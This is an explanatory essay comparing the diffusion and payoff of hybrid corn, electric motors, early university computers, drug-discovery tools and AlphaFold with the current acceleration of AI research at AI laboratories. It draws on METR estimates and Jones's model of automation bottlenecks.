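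But progress rose in two steps, from almost nothing to a steady pace and then to a faster steady pace, and did not keep accelerating. In percentage terms it has slowed, because an annual gain of 1.9 bushels was more than 4 per cent of the average yield in 1955 and is about 1 per cent of today's. Even this steady progress took a rising research effort. Hybrid corn is about as successful as a meta-invention gets, and it belongs on the third rung of the ladder.

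### The dynamo

Electric power took much longer to show benefits. It is more a general-purpose technology than a research method, but it is the standard example of a powerful invention that seemed to have little effect for decades. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David compared it with the computers of his day, whose effects economists could not yet see in productivity figures.

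Thomas Edison's first central power stations opened in the early 1880s. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. Manufacturing productivity did not start growing much faster until their share passed half, around 1920. The economist Paul David attributed roughly half of the speed-up in the 1920s to the spread of electric motors.

Part of this was an adoption delay, because factory owners had working steam engines and water wheels that it did not pay to scrap. But owners who did buy motors often gained little at first, because they used one large motor to turn the same overhead shafts and belts that a steam engine had turned. The large savings came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then do without the shafts, put up lighter single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine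 without stopping the rest. These changes required a new or rebuilt factory, and the wait for rebuilding was a payoff delay that a count of motors would not have shown.

Farmers could adopt hybrid seed without rebuilding anything, since they could plant it in the same fields with the same machinery. How soon a new research method brings benefits therefore depends partly on how much else its users have to change.

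### AI research on the same curve

The Anthropic figures that Chan and colleagues cite can also be converted to Griliches's scale. The share of work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. Assuming a ceiling of 100 per cent, that is a speed of 8.5, about eight times Iowa's. The speed for AI's share of approved code was 3.6, if the "low single digits" of January 2025 meant 3 per cent.

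Adoption outside the laboratories looks very different. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses, the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 per cent in autumn 2023 to 9.7 per cent in August 2025, a speed of about 0.5.

| What spread | Speed (b) | Time from 10 to 90 per cent of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Electric motors in American factories | 0.14 | About 30 years |
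| Hybrid corn in Alabama | 0.51 | 8.6 years |
| AI in American businesses | 0.5 | About 8 years |
| Hybrid corn in Iowa | 1.02 | 4.3 years |
| AI-written code at Anthropic | 3.6 | About 14 months |
| Anthropic's research work done by AI with only high-level supervision | 8.5 | About 6 months |

The rows for AI and motors each use two observations, so they are much rougher than the rows for corn. Griliches would have excluded the March observation used to calculate the 8.5, because he left out all observations below 5 per cent of the ceiling, where a small error makes a large difference. If the true figure for March was 2 per cent, the speed falls to 6.8.

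The ceiling, the level at which adoption stops rising, is a bigger problem because nobody can estimate it from the data until the curve begins to flatten. Anthropic's two figures fit ceilings of 100 per cent and 50 per cent equally well. AI would be doing 90 per cent of the work by around the end of 2026 if the ceiling is 100 per cent, but if it is 50 per cent, adoption was already past its fastest growth by August.

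Comparing companies is harder still because there is no agreed measure of how automated AI research is and each developer reports different statistics, as Tadepalli points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), for example, reports how often the company's agents succeed rather than how much of the work they have taken over. In October, agents completed without further help an estimated 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23 per cent in March.

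Agents' success varied a great deal by type of task. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at checking on training runs but failed 75 per cent of the time at writing code for inference, or running finished models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Different kinds of research work are thus a little like the corn regions, each with its own development delay. But a better general model can improve at many tasks at once, whereas a hybrid bred for Iowa was little use in Alabama.

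### Success on tasks and useful work

The tasks that agents do well tend to be short and have a clear test of success. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models less tidy tasks from its own work in November and graded the results by hand (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). No model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent of that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

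These results are compatible with OpenAI's. A system can finish nearly half of the well-defined tasks people give it and still be poor at deciding which tasks matter. Even with a score of 82 per cent, somebody also has to find and fix the faults, which takes time that a success rate does not measure.

The users' impressions are a poor guide to how much time they save. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, judged that a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports provided little evidence about the risk. METR's reasons included the small sample, the survey's framing, and its own earlier research showing that such answers are badly calibrated.

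In a trial in early 2025, METR randomly assigned whether 16 experienced programmers could use AI on each of 246 tasks in open-source software they knew well. The programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

By February 2026, METR (2026) had results from a repeat of the experiment with tools from late 2025. Programmers from the original group took about 18 per cent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4 per cent less. Neither result was clearly different from zero. The true gain was probably larger, because many programmers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The tools in both experiments are now at least about a year old, and a new experiment would be harder to run because fewer programmers agree to work without AI.

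### From use to faster progress

The most important measurable gain in AI research is faster improvement in AI itself. The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

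Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed it. If this is right, AI has already raised the rate of progress at one company. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

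However, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other laboratories. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

Progress has also sped up before without much help from AI. Epoch AI finds that the best scores on its capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Nine months later, AI was still writing only a few per cent of Anthropic's code. So a doubling of the pace does not by itself show that AI is doing the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's comparison period runs from March 2024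 to October 2025. Nearly all of that period falls after the earlier change, so METR has not simply counted the same speed-up twice.

Research activity has increased more than research progress. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's effective output, though others at METR disagree. According to Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with the company's measures of code and experiments.

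Estimates of how much more productive researchers must become to speed up progress by a given amount differ widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that progress would double if researchers worked about five times faster. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it was seeing. METR's result makes Anthropic's estimate look too pessimistic, unless the agents have helped far more than anyone has measured.

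### When the developer is also the user

An AI laboratory can adopt an improved system almost at once, because it is both developer and user and doesn't have to persuade sceptical customers or pay a sales force. Testing is also faster, since a programmer can compare two AI models in an afternoon, while a corn farmer could compare two kinds of seed only once a year.

Griliches's work suggests that another reason for the speed is that AI companies have an unusual amount to gain. Udinmwen reports that some of OpenAI's researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. OpenAI finds that use is growing faster among researchers than among its other teams. Both groups work for the same firm, so common ownership can't be the whole explanation. The researchers probably have more work that the agents do well.

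Common ownership does much less to shorten the development delay. OpenAI introduced Codex, a model that writes code, in 2021, yet AI still wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code at the start of 2025. Anthropic's programmers were free to build and use such models and had every reason to. The models were most likely not yet good enough. Agents still fail at most tasks in some areas, such as OpenAI's inference code. There the laboratories, like Alabama's farmers, are waiting for technology that works well enough.

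How long a new research method takes to produce results depends on how much of the research process has to change. Code that AI agents write in a day may lead to a better model only after experiments and a long training run. Laboratories can shorten this wait by improving an existing model after its main training. They may also have to reorganise their work, much as factory owners had to before they profited from giving each machine its own motor.

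So far the payoff delay seems to have been months. If we interpolate between Anthropic's two figures for code, AI began to write more than half of it around the end of 2025. METR thinks other factors probably contributed more than AI to the acceleration at that time, and that AI accounted for most of it by the autumn of 2026. This delay is far closer to that of hybrid corn, which paid off in one season, than to that of the dynamo. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

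### Outside the laboratories

A software feedback loop needs fast adoption only in the few companies that build the most advanced AI. Faster progress in medicine, manufacturing or the wider economy requires adoption by hospitals, factories and ordinary firms, where all three delays apply. A tool that works for programmers may need new data and testing before a hospital can use it. Many firms have less to gain than an AI laboratory, and some will have to rebuild their procedures before they benefit. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI systems far better than people at everything might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulatory approval all take time.

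The Census Bureau's figures are more than a year old, and adoption may have sped up since. Even so, the gap between 0.5 and 8.5 is so large that we can infer very little about the wider economy from the laboratories' figures, or about the laboratories from figures for the wider economy. Years of AI progress could pass inside a few companies before most businesses had changed how they work. Hybrid corn also spread unevenly. In 1940 it covered 90 per cent of Iowa's corn acreage but, according to Griliches's curve, less than a fifth of 1 per cent of Alabama's.

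## How much did the first computers speed up science?

The digital computer took over calculation, a task common to many fields, whereas hybrid breeding changed work on a few crops. Universities got their first computers at different times, so economists can compare research at those that had one with research at those that didn't yet. *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science* (Aldighieri and Malpassi, 2026) makes this comparison by matching records of 2,200 computer installations at 184 American universities to papers published up to 1970.

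### Who had a computer

Before the Second World War, a large calculation could take a team of clerks months with desk calculators and punched-card machines. ENIAC, completed in 1946, was about 1,000 times faster than earlier machines, and its users could program it for many kinds of problem. Even so, in the late 1940s the computer pioneer Howard Aiken said there would never be enough work for more than one or two such computers.

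Scientists disagreed with him, but they had to wait for money. The UNIVAC I, an early commercial model, cost $1.5 million in 1951, or about $15 million in 2025 prices. New York University got one in November 1952 through a joint venture with the Atomic Energy Commission. The University of Chicago got the same model in May 1958 as a gift from the manufacturer. The first universities in the sample had computers in 1951, and the last in 1969.

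Borrowing time on another university's machine was difficult. Staff at Oregon State University could exchange data with a computer in Los Angeles for at most an hour and a half a day, and some travelled there to correct their programs. About half of all machines were in shared centres that served a whole campus, so access depended mainly on where a researcher worked.

### How the comparison works

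Universities that bought computers early may have been growing faster than the rest anyway, so Aldighieri and Malpassi also compared fields within each university. They classified subfields as calculation-heavy or not by searching papers from 1940 to 1944 for signs of heavy calculation, such as mentions of desk calculators, slide rules and matrix inversion. Because these papers came out before digital computers existed, any growth that computers later caused in a field could not affect how it was classified.

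The comparison then has three steps:

1. For each university and year, measure the gap in output between calculation-heavy subfields and the others.
2. See how that gap changes after the university gets its first computer.
3. Subtract the change in the gap over the same years at universities that still have no computer.

In an invented example, every group of fields starts with 100 papers a year. At a university that gets a computer, calculation-heavy fields rise to 150 papers and the others to 120, a ratio of 1.25. At a university without one, they rise to 130 and 120, a ratio of 1.08. Dividing 1.25 by 1.08 gives 1.15, so the computer raised the relative output of calculation-heavy fields by about 15 per cent. The calculation cancels out general growth at either university and any nationwide boom in calculation-heavy fields.

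The estimated effect depends heavily on the comparison group. A standard regression also compares new adopters with universities that had owned computers for years and were still gaining from them. When Aldighieri and Malpassi ran one, the arrival of a computer appeared to reduce the number of papers that mentioned computers.

The paper's design can't separate the effect of a university's computer from that of a boom in quantitative research that began there at the same time. The paper points out that the money for computers often came from gifts or special equipment grants rather than general research budgets, which makes such a coincidence less likely. But a sponsor like the Atomic Energy Commission had reasons to support physics as well as computing, so some of the measured effect could be due to other funding.

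### What changed

Papers that mentioned computers appeared as soon as the machines did. After ten years, a typical university was publishing about 25 more such papers a year, roughly a tenth of its searchable output. By then, calculation-heavy physical sciences had gained about 15 per cent in papers and 22 per cent in citations per paper relative to other physical sciences. The social sciences gained 10 per cent in papers and 32 per cent in citations per paper. The results for the life and health sciences were weak or unclear, as expected for fields that had done little calculation before the war and were slow to take up computers.

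These figures would understate the benefit if computers helped the other fields too. Aldighieri and Malpassi therefore also compared the same subfield at universities with and without a computer. The first two rows of the table give the resulting estimates for physical and social sciences near the top and bottom of the prewar ranking. The last column combines papers and citations per paper into total citations.

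| Comparison | Papers | Citations per paper | Total citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most calculation-heavy fields, with and without a computer | +31% | +51% | +98% |
| Least calculation-heavy fields, with and without a computer | +17% | +24% | +45% |
| Most relative to least calculation-heavy | +12% | +22% | +36% |
| Physical sciences, calculation-heavy relative to other fields | +15% | +22% | +40% |
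| Social sciences, calculation-heavy relative to other fields | +10% | +32% | +45% |

The 45 per cent rise in total citations in the second row is suspiciously large for fields that had hardly any calculations to do. Universities may have bought computers while they were expanding generally, and the second set of estimates cannot correct for that. If so, the computer's own effect is closer to the 36 to 45 per cent in the last three rows. The effect is closer to the doubling in the first row if computers did help every field.

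### A huge speed-up and a modest gain

Aldighieri and Malpassi estimate that computing speed rose about 100,000-fold between 1945 and 1970. That is almost 17 doublings, while output in the most affected fields, measured by total citations, doubled at most once.

The ratio is rough, partly because the 100,000-fold rise is from early computers to later ones, while the study estimates the effect of having a computer at all. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007), the source of the speed figures, allows a closer match. It assigns a computing power of 1 to a person who can add two five-digit numbers by hand in seven seconds and multiply them in 80. The median machine scored 18 in 1900 to 1939, 118,000 in the 1950s and 2.9 million in the 1960s. So a scientist who replaced a prewar calculator with a typical 1950s computer got about 6,600 times as much computing power,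 or 160,000 times as much with one from the 1960s.

Cost may be a better guide than speed, because a whole campus often shared one computer. By Nordhaus's figures, the cost of a given amount of computing fell by a factor of about 2,700 between 1900–1939 and the 1960s. Measured by cost, the task speed-up is smaller but still more than a thousand times the gain in output.

The output figures also have problems. OpenAlex, the database behind the study, lists the authors' universities for only a tenth of papers from the period. Calculation-heavy fields also attracted more authors, so part of the rise in papers came from extra people. Some of them may have moved from universities without computers, much as towns with printing presses could take growth from their neighbours.

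More citations don't necessarily mean more discoveries either. Papers that mentioned computers received about 20 per cent more citations than comparable papers, including others by the same authors. But later researchers cited them more often for a method or concept, and less often for an established finding, than they cited the comparable papers. Patents did not cite the papers that mentioned computers more often, and these papers scored no higher on a measure of disruption, which tracks whether later papers cite a work without also citing the earlier research it built on.

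The same measures can miss a very large gain. In 1958 John Kendrew used Cambridge University's EDSAC computer to work out the three-dimensional structure of myoglobin, which no one had done for any protein before. He shared a 1962 Nobel Prize for this line of work. A count of papers treats such a result the same as a routine calculation, and citations capture only part of the difference.

Better measures would still be unlikely to show a gain of several thousand times instead of a doubling, because calculation was only one part of research and computers did little to speed up the rest.

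### Problems waiting for a tool

The computer produced benefits much sooner than the dynamo did. Universities took 18 years to get their first computers, but those that had one gained within a decade. Aldighieri and Malpassi think this was because scientists already had a stock of problems they understood but could not compute. Plasma physicists, for example, had written equations they had no practical way to solve.

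Weather forecasting is the clearest case. In 1922 Lewis Fry Richardson published a method for calculating the weather from the equations of air flow, but the arithmetic was far too slow to do by hand. Jule Charney and colleagues produced the first successful forecast of this kind on ENIAC in 1950. Even this advance depended on better theory as well as the computer. Richardson's own trial forecast had been badly wrong, and Charney's team used simpler equations that left out the fast-moving waves that had spoiled it.

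Some statistical evidence supports the idea of a backlog. Papers that mentioned computers were more likely to cite work that other researchers had long neglected. Their oldest reference was also 1.3 years older on average, compared with a typical age of 20 years. This difference is small, and their median reference was slightly more recent than in other papers, so most of this research did not revive old ideas.

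Economists also had problems that needed faster computers. In the 1940s Wassily Leontief needed six weeks on an electromechanical computer to invert one table of 39 rows and columns, a step in his model of how industries supply one another. In 1948 he expected that ENIAC would soon show what public works would end a depression. But *It's computers, stupid!* (Backhouse and Cherrier, 2017) disputes the common view that economists knew what to do and lacked only computing power. Two of the approaches that needed the most computing in the 1960s and 1970s were large models of the national economy and models of many markets at once. Economists lost enthusiasm for both just as better hardware made them easier to run, and methods that needed much less computing became popular.

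This happened mostly after 1970, so it doesn't contradict the gains that Aldighieri and Malpassi found in the social sciences. But it means a backlog can produce many well-cited papers without leading to lasting progress. Researchers may not find out whether the problems were worth solving that way until they have the tool.

### Does AI research have a backlog?

AI agents mainly reduce the work of writing code and carrying out well-defined research tasks. A laboratory with many promising ideas that nobody has had time to program could therefore benefit very quickly. Epoch AI's finding that models tend to reuse existing ideas would matter less there, because the laboratory would already have ideas to test. Agents would help much less with ideas that can't be tested for lack of chips, because a large training run needs the same computing power whoever writes the code. Nobody seems to have measured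 how many ideas of each kind laboratories have.

In chess, computers were powerful enough to play at world-champion level before programmers knew how to make them do it. According to a study cited in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), a modern chess program running on a 1994 desktop computer would have played at the level of the world champion, Garry Kasparov. IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue reached that level several years later, with far more computing power. Today's AI chips may likewise be capable of much more than current software gets out of them, which is encouraging for anyone who expects a software feedback loop. But this is a different kind of backlog, because Richardson's successors had a method to start from, whereas chess programmers in 1994 still had to discover better ones. AI systems would need to be good at finding new ideas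 to exploit an opportunity like that.

### One-time release or lasting pace

The 40 per cent gain in total citations in the physical sciences amounts to about 3.4 per cent of extra growth a year for ten years. The study can't show whether the gain lasted, because after 1969 no universities without a computer were left for comparison. Research output would have fallen back after a while if computers had only cleared a backlog, but stayed higher if they had also made later projects easier. Even a lasting gain might have depended on a steady supply of better computers, since universities kept buying new machines and half of them had installed at least eight by 1971.

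Later weather forecasts improved at a fairly steady pace because the computing power behind them grew exponentially. Thompson and colleagues estimate that ten times more computing power makes a three-day temperature forecast about a third of a degree more accurate, and that improving it by another third of a degree takes another tenfold increase.

The figures for oil exploration show how much growth in computing can be needed just to offset harder problems. At BP, each tenfold increase in computing was associated with a rise of 43 percentage points in the drilling success rate, but the rate fell by 14 points a year if computing stayed the same, because the easier wells were running out. At those rates, BP needed about ten times more computing every three years to find oil as often as before. These figures are correlations within a single company.

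Computers thus did more than help scientists solve a backlog of problems. In weather forecasting, they supported decades of progress, but that progress was steady and relied on exponential growth in computing power. Progress in automated AI research could instead accelerate if the results improved the AI systems doing the research quickly enough.

METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, but the estimate covers too short a period to show whether the speedup will last. If agents are mostly working through ideas that staff already had, progress should slow again as those ideas run out, even if the agents keep getting better at writing code.

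## Why have large gains in one research step often left the whole process little faster?

Computers made calculation thousands of times cheaper, yet research output in the fields they affected most no more than doubled. Drug discovery is a more extreme case. Several of its steps became far cheaper, while the cost of each new drug rose about a hundredfold.

### Cheaper steps, costlier drugs

Most drugs work by binding to a particular protein in the body and changing what it does. Researchers therefore pick a protein that seems to matter in a disease, make or collect candidate molecules, and screen them to see which bind. They then test the best candidates in cells, then animals, and finally people.

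The early steps of drug discovery became much faster or cheaper. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) cites estimates that the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s. DNA sequencing, which helps identify promising proteins, became more than a billion times faster after the 1970s. The cost of screening a library of compounds fell to a tenth of its mid-1990s level.

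Meanwhile, drug companies had to spend far more for each new medicine. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues compared new drug approvals by the US Food and Drug Administration with companies' spending on research and development. After inflation, the number of new drugs per billion dollars halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010, a roughly hundredfold fall. They called this Eroom's Law, reversing the name of Moore's Law, which describes the exponential improvement of computer chips. The ratio fell because spending grew while approvals stayed at 20 to 30 a year, as Scannell explains in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*.

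A bottleneck alone can't explain this record. If screening gets ten times cheaper and clinical trials stay the same, a new drug should still cost slightly less. Something else must have become worse, or at least more demanding.

Part of the answer is that new drugs now have to meet a higher standard. Regulators ask for more evidence than they did in the 1960s, and doctors can no longer experiment on patients as freely. A new drug must also compete with older ones whose patents have expired, which often sell for a tenth of the price of a branded drug. These generics made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and make up more than 90 per cent today. Scannell and Bosley also suspect that the tests companies use to choose drug candidates have become worse at predicting what will work in people.

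### Why a better test beats a faster one

The *predictive validity* of a test is how closely its ranking of candidates matches the ranking researchers would get by trying every candidate in patients. Scannell and Bosley express it as a correlation, where 0 means the test is useless and 1 means it ranks candidates perfectly.

If the correlation between test scores and real benefits falls from 0.4 to 0.3, the loss can cancel a roughly hundredfold gain in screening. Suppose that scores and benefits both follow a bell curve, and measure each in standard deviations from the average. A candidate's expected benefit is then its test score multiplied by the correlation. The best of 1,000 random candidates will score about 3.2, so with a correlation of 0.4 its expected benefit is about 1.3. With a correlation of 0.3, a candidate needs a score of about 4.3 for the same expected benefit, and a company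 would have to screen roughly 100,000 candidates to find one.

Scannell and Bosley reached a similar result with a fuller model, in which good candidates are rare and companies pursue only those that score above a threshold. A change of 0.1 in the correlation often mattered more than a tenfold change in the number of candidates screened, although many people in the industry would dismiss such a change as experimental noise. When the correlation was very low, extra screening hardly helped. Several weak tests were a poor substitute for one good test. In one comparison, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 found one good candidate for every 14 screened, while three tests in a row at 0.6 found one for every 70.

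They argue that the tests got worse because good ones fell out of use once they had led to effective drugs. Researchers used animal models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure to find drugs that also worked in people. Once those drugs became cheap generics, companies had little commercial reason to keep using the models to find more. Research moved to diseases such as Alzheimer's and advanced cancers, for which the available models predict poorly. A poor model can stay in use for decades because it doesn't lead to a drug that would make it unnecessary.

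This explains how the decline could last for 60 years while the tools kept improving. But Scannell and Bosley offer it as a hypothesis, and no one has measured how the average correlation changed. Measuring it would be difficult because companies rarely test rejected candidates in people. The model shows that a small loss of predictive validity would have been enough to offset the gains in screening, but not that such a loss occurred.

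Events since 2010 give the hypothesis some support. The decline stopped around then, and approvals have roughly doubled. Scannell attributes part of the recovery to drugs for rare diseases with a simple genetic cause, for which researchers can build more predictive models. Each of these drugs treats fewer patients, so the recovery is larger when measured by the number of drugs than by their effect on health.

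The recovery in efficiency has been small. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024) covers the 200 largest drug companies and more than 80,000 clinical trials between 2012 and 2023. It puts the cost of a novel drug at over $3.5 billion and finds that efficiency has stabilised but shown no sustained improvement, largely because so many candidates still fail late in clinical trials. Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* estimates that the average cost of bringing a drug to launch rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025. Expected returns recovered from 1.2 per cent in 2022 to 7 per cent in 2025, but they would be only 2.9 per cent without GLP-1 therapies, the new drugs for obesity and diabetes.

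### What AlphaFold sped up

Science, regulation and markets all changed over the 60-year history of drug discovery, so the effect of any one change is hard to isolate. The effect of AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, is easier to isolate because it performs one well-defined task and became available almost all at once.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which determines what the protein does and which molecules can bind to it. Determining one shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. DeepMind's AlphaFold2 predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids, often about as accurately as an experiment. In July 2021 DeepMind released 365,000 predicted structures for free, and a year later its predictions covered more than 200 million proteins. Researchers had determined about 130,000 structures by experiment in the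 half-century before.

*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that experiments to determine protein structures continued at almost the same rate after AlphaFold's release. More than 60 per cent of the structures deposited near the end of the study, in early 2024, came from data collected after the release, so researchers were not just finishing old projects. Leading journals published such work as often as before. Researchers as a whole did not shift to proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly, although another study found such a shift within narrow classes of protein.

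One reason is that a prediction doesn't tell researchers everything an experiment can. AlphaFold usually gives a protein's default shape, but a drug researcher may need to know its shape when a particular molecule is attached. Some predictions are also wrong. A comparison of about 100 predicted and experimental structures found that roughly a tenth of the amino acids AlphaFold had placed with very high confidence were in the wrong position. Hill and Stein also consider the possibility that experienced scientists prefer to keep doing what they are trained to do.

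AlphaFold did change how researchers determine protein structures by experiment. In the most common method, they fire X-rays at a protein crystal and then work out the structure from the resulting pattern. This last step is much easier if they can start from a similar known structure. For proteins with no known relative, AlphaFold's predictions provided a starting point where there had been none, and the share of X-ray projects that used this shortcut rose by 21 percentage points from just under half.

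*AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025), an Innovation Growth Lab study, reports that researchers who built on AlphaFold2 deposited experimental structures at a rate 45 to 49 per cent higher than a baseline group of structural biologists. This seems to contradict the finding that experimental work hardly changed, but Hill and Stein counted the whole field's output, while this study compared adopters with others. Adopters may have been too few to change the total much, or they may have been unusually productive researchers who would have deposited more structures anyway. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson tried to correct for such differences but say they can't rule them out. They also treat citing AlphaFold2 as a sign of using it. Adopters published only 2.5 per cent more papers, so even a large real gain in structures would have led to little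 extra published research.

### From structures to biology and drugs

To test whether the predictions helped other research, Hill and Stein used a comparison like the one between universities with and without computers. About 8 per cent of the proteins in a curated database of important proteins already had an experimental structure in 2021. The predictions added little to what researchers knew about these, but were often the first structural information about the rest. Hill and Stein therefore counted papers on each protein from 2017 to 2024, excluding papers that reported structures, and checked whether work on the proteins without an earlier structure grew faster after the release.

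At the start, proteins with a known structure had 9 to 18 times as many papers on average as the newly covered proteins, so the comparison uses percentage growth, which had been similar in both groups before 2021. After that, research on the newly covered proteins rose by 16 to 25 per cent relative to the others, and by 2024 the difference had reached 35 to 40 per cent.

Andrea Pauli's work on fertilisation in zebrafish shows how a prediction can help. Her laboratory knew that Bouncer, a protein on the egg, was essential for fertilisation, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of Tmem81, a protein with no previously known role in reproduction. This led the team to suspect that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins join to recognise Bouncer, and they then ran experiments to confirm this.

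The figures measure a change relative to well-known proteins, so some of it may be work that moved away from those proteins. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) also finds that structural biologists had been studying fewer and fewer novel proteins for years, and that this decline stopped after the release. Even if none of the extra papers replaced work on well-known proteins, total protein research would have grown by only about a tenth over the period, because the well-known 8 per cent attracted roughly half of all papers.

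The next step toward a drug is to test which small molecules bind to a protein. Hill and Stein found no detectable rise in these tests for the newly covered proteins. This is only weak evidence that nothing changed, because the estimate is imprecise. Only 1 per cent of the proteins had any recorded tests, and companies keep many of their results private.

A structure may not be enough because, before anyone pays to screen molecules against a protein, they want evidence that it plays a part in a disease, which usually takes long experiments in cells and animals. A shortage of possible targets is a less likely explanation. An American research programme estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15 per cent of them. Papers linking the newly covered proteins to disease have become more common since about 2023, so drug research may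 follow. We can't tell from three years of data whether AlphaFold's effect on drugs will be small or just delayed.

### How high is the ceiling?

Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) provides a way to calculate how much one faster step speeds up research as a whole. It treats research as a large set of tasks and makes the rate of progress depend on three quantities. The *automation share*, γ, is the fraction of tasks that machines do. M is how productive the machines are at those tasks, and θ determines how far plenty of one task can make up for a shortage of another.

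If r(j) is the amount of task j that researchers get done, the rate of progress is proportional to

[∫ r(j)^θ dj]^(1/θ)

The formula is a kind of average. When θ is 1, it is the ordinary average, so gains in one task can raise the whole without limit. When θ is below zero, the smallest values dominate, so slow tasks become bottlenecks. At θ = −1, it is the harmonic mean, which is used to average speeds over equal distances. In the limit as θ falls towards minus infinity, tasks can't substitute for one another, and the overall pace depends only on the scarcest task.

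Progress reaches its ceiling as M goes to infinity with γ fixed. The starting point is *cost parity*, where a machine does its tasks for the same price as a person. Suppose one unit of any task costs one unit of money and the laboratory has a budget of D.

1. At parity, the best plan is to spend equally on every task. Each gets D, so the average is also D.
2. When the machines become infinitely productive, their tasks cost nothing. The laboratory moves its whole budget to the remaining tasks, a share 1−γ of the total, and each of those now gets D/(1−γ).
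3. The machines' output is infinite, but an infinite number raised to a negative power is zero, so it drops out of the sum. What remains is [(1−γ) · (D/(1−γ))^θ]^(1/θ).
4. This simplifies to D · (1−γ)^((1−θ)/θ). Dividing by the original D gives the largest possible speed-up, (1−γ)^((1−θ)/θ).

| Share of tasks that machines do | Ceiling at θ = −1 | Ceiling with no substitution |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 times | 2 times |
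| 90% | 100 times | 10 times |

With half the tasks automated, the laboratory can double its spending on the other half, which is enough to double progress. If θ is −1, abundant machine work also partly makes up for the scarcity of work on the remaining tasks, and this doubles progress again.

The benefit of moving money depends on whether money can buy more of the slow work. Jones assumes that wages and prices stay the same, which is reasonable for a single laboratory but less so if every laboratory wants the same few experts. Some steps also take a fixed amount of time regardless of spending. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* gives examples from biomedical research, such as the 12 to 18 months it takes to win a grant and the months needed to breed mice with the right genes. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5 per cent of a project, doing them 100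 times faster shortens the project by less than 5 per cent. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a computer science rule for how much speeding up one part of a system speeds up the whole. For tasks done one after another, it gives the lower ceilings in the table, 2 and 10.

The evidence on θ is thin. Jones relies mainly on a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields. It estimated that θ was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median one. But the study compared teams of different people, and machines may not combine with people in the same way. The experience with computers also suggests that θ is low, since almost free calculation would have raised research output far more if θ were large.

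With θ = −1, the formula gives the 40 per cent gain in that case if calculation took up about 15 per cent of research costs before computers made it nearly free. With no substitution, the share would have to be about 29 per cent. Citations are a rough measure of progress, but neither share seems implausible for fields that had relied on teams of clerks, so the modest gain doesn't need a special explanation.

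Starting from cost parity gives a generous estimate, because it counts all the gains since the machines first became worth using. Where machines are already much cheaper than people, researchers have had part of that gain, and the rest depends on the share of today's spending that goes on machine tasks. About a third of research spending goes on things other than staff. If all the tasks behind that third became free, progress at θ = −1 would be 2.25 times as fast. If AI could do only half of them, because the rest need equipment such as microscopes and particle accelerators, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

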